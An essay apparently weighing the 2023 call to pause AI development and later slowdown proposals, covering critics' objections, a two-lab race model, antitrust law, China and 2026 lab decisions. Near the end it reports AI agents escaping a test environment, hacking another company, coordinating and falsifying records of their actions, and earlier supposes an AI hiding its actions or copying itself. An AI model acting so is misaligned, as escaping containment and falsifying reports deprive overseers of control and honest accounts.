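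He disagreed with FLI mainly about how close the danger was. He had no doubt that machines would equal or surpass human intelligence in every domain within the next few decades, but he thought the current models had a very superficial understanding of the world. He said that a person reading eight hours a day would need about 22,000 years to read a model's training text, whereas a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours. He didn't believe that larger language models would close this gap. He compared discussing the safety of human-level AI before anyone had at least a blueprint for it to designing seatbelts before the car exists.

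LeCun also thought it unrealistic that AI would want to dominate people. He argued that humans have that drive because they are a social species, and that engineers can choose an AI's objectives and make it submissive. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who feared that an AI would kill people out of indifference. LeCun argued more convincingly that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would probably be clever enough to give it good objectives. Yudkowsky denied this because he thought capabilities were far ahead of any understanding of how to control them.

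They differed most over whether people could learn from mistakes. LeCun expected developers to try a system on a small scale, find the real harms and correct them, as engineers had done with cars and aircraft. Ng added that governments could order companies to shut down their servers, whereas nobody can call back an escaped virus. He therefore rejected the comparison, popular among the pause's supporters, with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for genetic research. This reasoning is sensible if the first serious failure is small and people notice it. If an AI can hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere, trials and shutdowns offer much less protection.

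LeCun thought Bengio had signed partly for political reasons, because he distrusted companies that control a technology for profit. Bengio did tell reporters that AI was creating a dangerous concentration of power, but he also wanted time for governments to understand and audit the systems. Others shared LeCun's view of the danger. In July more than 1,370 people signed a letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, saying AI was "not an existential threat to humanity", as Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'*. They too wanted strong regulation, along with professional standards for the people who build AI.

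LeCun has hardly changed his mind. By January 2026 he had left Meta and still did not believe that scaling up language models would lead to superintelligence, according to Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026). Angelo (2026) reported that in May LeCun saw "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions. Language models have become far more capable since his conversation with Ng, which makes it riskier to put off safety work until a blueprint for human-level AI exists.

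## Could the labs have stopped together?

Most of the letter's critics argued about whether a pause was desirable or whether the danger was real. Pichai instead asked what it would mean for Google to stop if the other labs carried on. FLI believed that the labs would be glad to stop together. The disagreement depends on what a lab would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped.

### A two-lab example

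Suppose there are only two labs, and each must race or pause without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates, and show how much each outcome is worth to one lab. The other lab faces the same choice.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Pause | 3 | 1 |
| Race, with a government penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, a lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing if its rival pauses, and 2 by racing and 1 by pausing if its rival races. So the lab races whatever the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example of a collective action problem. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each lab does better by breaking it. A government penalty of 2 lowers the payoffs for racing to 2 and 0, which makes pausing the better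 choice in both cases.

If FLI is right about what the labs want, the numbers are different. Suppose a joint pause is worth 4 to each lab and racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner would be afraid of what it had built. The other two outcomes stay the same. A lab that is confident its rival will pause now prefers to pause too, so a mutual promise is enough if each lab believes the other. If each thinks the other will probably race, both will race, even though both would prefer to pause together.

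Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the labs in the first situation, but the evidence is less clear. Pausing alone is the worst outcome in both situations, so a lab that complains it can't stop alone could be in either. Pichai's question about the others and the employees' complaint in *Pacing the Frontier* about competitive pressure fit both.

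Anthropic came closer to answering the question in June 2026, when it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. FLI had attributed this preference to the labs three years earlier. But only Anthropic stated it, and the offer committed the company to little, since nobody had yet built the means of verification it depended on.

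### What would have counted as a pause

A promise to pause would do little unless the labs agreed on what it forbade. The Future of Life Institute raised the objection in its own FAQs that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and answered it by proposing a compute threshold. This is practical because a company can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, but can learn what the model can do only afterwards.

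The threshold also had weaknesses. OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so its rivals could only estimate the limit. As algorithms improve, a lab can also get a better model from the same amount of computation, which is why Yudkowsky wanted any cap to fall over time. Algorithmic progress matters much less over six months than over several years, so a rough figure that every lab accepted would probably have been enough for the pause FLI requested.

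At an MIT event in April 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He was right, but OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and could have supplied a figure for where the pause should start more easily than anyone else.

Checking that the labs had stopped would have been harder. Anthropic points out that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the equipment has many other uses. A lab that secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify agreements about complex technology, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build. It also wants any pause to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. FLI had set a minimum length but did not say who would decide when the pause could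 end.

Inspection and punishment depend on each other. In the first version of the example, a penalty of 2 works only if a racing lab expects inspectors to catch it more than half the time. Inspection is also weak without a penalty. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this argument against Anthropic's plan for independent monitoring. He writes that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

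### The legal obstacle

Even if the labs had wanted to promise each other a pause, American competition law might have stopped them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing products.

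Safety may not be an adequate defence. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

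A pause becomes legally riskier as it becomes more likely to work. A lab that stops on its own faces little risk under the Sherman Act, but its rivals can carry on. If the labs make commitments, notify one another of dangerous results and punish anyone who breaks the rules, the pause is more likely to hold, but these arrangements are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. Felstead describes a middle course in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses. He considers this easier to defend but still risky.

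A law ordering the labs to stop would largely solve the problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. This is a better argument for Pichai's view that governments had to be involved than any Mollman reports him making.

### Rivals outside the agreement

An American law would not bind China. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", as Mollman quotes him.

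One of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) two replies was that six months was too short for others to catch up. This is plausible, but FLI had also admitted that the work it wanted done would take longer, and the argument doesn't cover a longer pause. The lead is not large now. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

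FLI's other reply was that nobody "wins" by developing powerful systems that may be uncontrollable. Chinese developers who believed this would have their own reason to stop, but those who didn't would see an American pause as an opportunity, even if they were wrong about the danger.

Hinton's objection also assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a slowdown, disputes this in *How to pace the US frontier*. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and could also steal American models and algorithms. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. An American pause would therefore help China less than Hinton feared, but only while China was behind.

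Bill Gates told Reuters in April 2023 that he didn't think asking one particular group to pause would solve the challenges. The letter was addressed to all AI labs, but FLI acknowledged that only "a very small pool of actors" could train systems beyond GPT-4, so in practice it was asking one group. A small group makes a joint pause easier, because each lab has to trust all the others. Suppose a lab has five rivals and will pause only if it thinks all five probably will. If each is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, there is a 59 per cent chance that all of them do, and the lab pauses. If each is 85 per cent likely, the chance falls to 44 per cent and the lab doesn't pause. Gates's doubt becomes more serious the longer a pause lasts, because more companies become able to train such systems.

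### The 1975 precedent

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) main evidence that researchers can stop together was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because the experiments might be hazardous. According to FLI, leading scientists and government experts at the conference prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for safe research, and biotechnology went on to make huge progress. The comparison has some force because the biologists stopped voluntarily and, like FLI, wanted to halt only the most worrying part of their field.

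But most of the biologists worked at universities and depended on public grants. A scientist who waited might lose credit for a discovery, but their employer would not lose its market. The agencies that funded the research could also refuse money to anyone who broke the rules, so the biologists already had something close to the penalty in the two-lab example. The AI labs of 2023 were competing for customers and investors, who had no reason to punish a company for training a larger model.

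The biologists could also describe the experiments that worried them by the genes and organisms involved, while nobody could say in advance what a model larger than GPT-4 would be able to do. Ng's objection to the comparison is about how urgent a pause was, but the differences in money and enforcement are more relevant to whether the labs could have managed one.

### What the labs did in 2023

The six months passed without an agreed pause. Felstead writes that no lab paused, because none could be confident the others would follow.

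At the same MIT event, Altman said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time", he said. If that was true, OpenAI could have promised not to train GPT-5 for six months with little change to its plans, and challenged Google to match it.

But Altman was correcting a mistake rather than making a promise. "Some time" could mean almost anything, and OpenAI could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 under another name. He agreed with parts of the letter and, according to Business Insider, pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it. This gave the company time to study the model's safety, but it delayed only the release, not the training.

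Google was training its next model at the time. On 10 May, less than six weeks after the *Hard Fork* interview came out, Google (2023) announced that Gemini was "still in training" and already had impressive abilities "not seen in prior models". It promised to test Gemini rigorously for safety before release. The announcement is consistent with what Pichai had told the hosts, but it doesn't show whether the run would have broken the pause, because Google gave no figure for the computation involved and FLI had set no threshold.

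None of this proves that FLI was wrong about what the labs wanted, because two labs that both wanted to stop but didn't trust each other could have behaved the same way.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

FLI's next major attempt, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, called for a prohibition with no end date. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter. Hinton signed it, although he had opposed the 2023 pause. He may not have changed his mind, because a prohibition that also applied to China would meet his objection. Harrison Dupré noted in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* that Altman, Amodei and even Musk had not signed.

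The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement gave no details of how to carry out such a prohibition. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

The people running the labs' research took up that task in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei, whereas FLI's 2023 letter had attracted hardly anyone from the leading labs. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, Axios reported. But *Pacing the Frontier* requested less than FLI's letter had, because it asked for the tools for slowing down without committing the signatories' companies to using them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing these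 tools before the government got involved.

A week before the employees published their statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. After outside researchers investigated the attack, Newton returned to the case for slowing down in a column of 31 August, subtitled "The AI industry is begging for a slowdown. Maybe we should listen?" *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) describes how the agents worked together and falsified records of their actions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

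This is much stronger evidence for a slowdown than the fake photographs and chatbots of Newton's 2023 column. The attack also took place during OpenAI's internal tests, which a rule on product releases would not cover. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of the companies calling for a slower pace. In September, Newton (2026) conceded in *The AI safety vibe shift* that people could reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing or of seeking favourable regulation, but he still thought their warnings should be taken seriously. He had treated the letter's signatories in much the same way.

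On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but mentions no limit on the pace of development. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". So the leading American labs can agree to a common text, at least when it doesn't require any of them to stop.

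### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he did want to slow down, and proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Such a law would work like the penalty in the first version of the example, because it would bind every American lab at once.

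Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he says the delay is meant to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

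The AI Futures Project thought the effect on safety would be far smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind it slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress that would have followed the training run isn't lost. By contrast, the group expects Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.

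FLI's pause had the same gap, because it would have stopped large training runs but not other research. Six months without such runs might therefore have delayed dangerous systems by less than six months. The 2026 ratio doesn't apply to 2023, though, because AI did far less of the research then.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about pausing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

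Anthropic's delay weakens the claim that competition makes any voluntary slowdown impossible. Axios reported that OpenAI had also paused model training after the Hugging Face attack. A leading company can evidently put off a training run for a while when it has a strong enough reason. But Anthropic chose a delay it could tolerate and kept its researchers working. It also acted without a promise from its rivals, so its decision isn't evidence that they would have joined a pause, or that Anthropic would have kept to a longer one without them.
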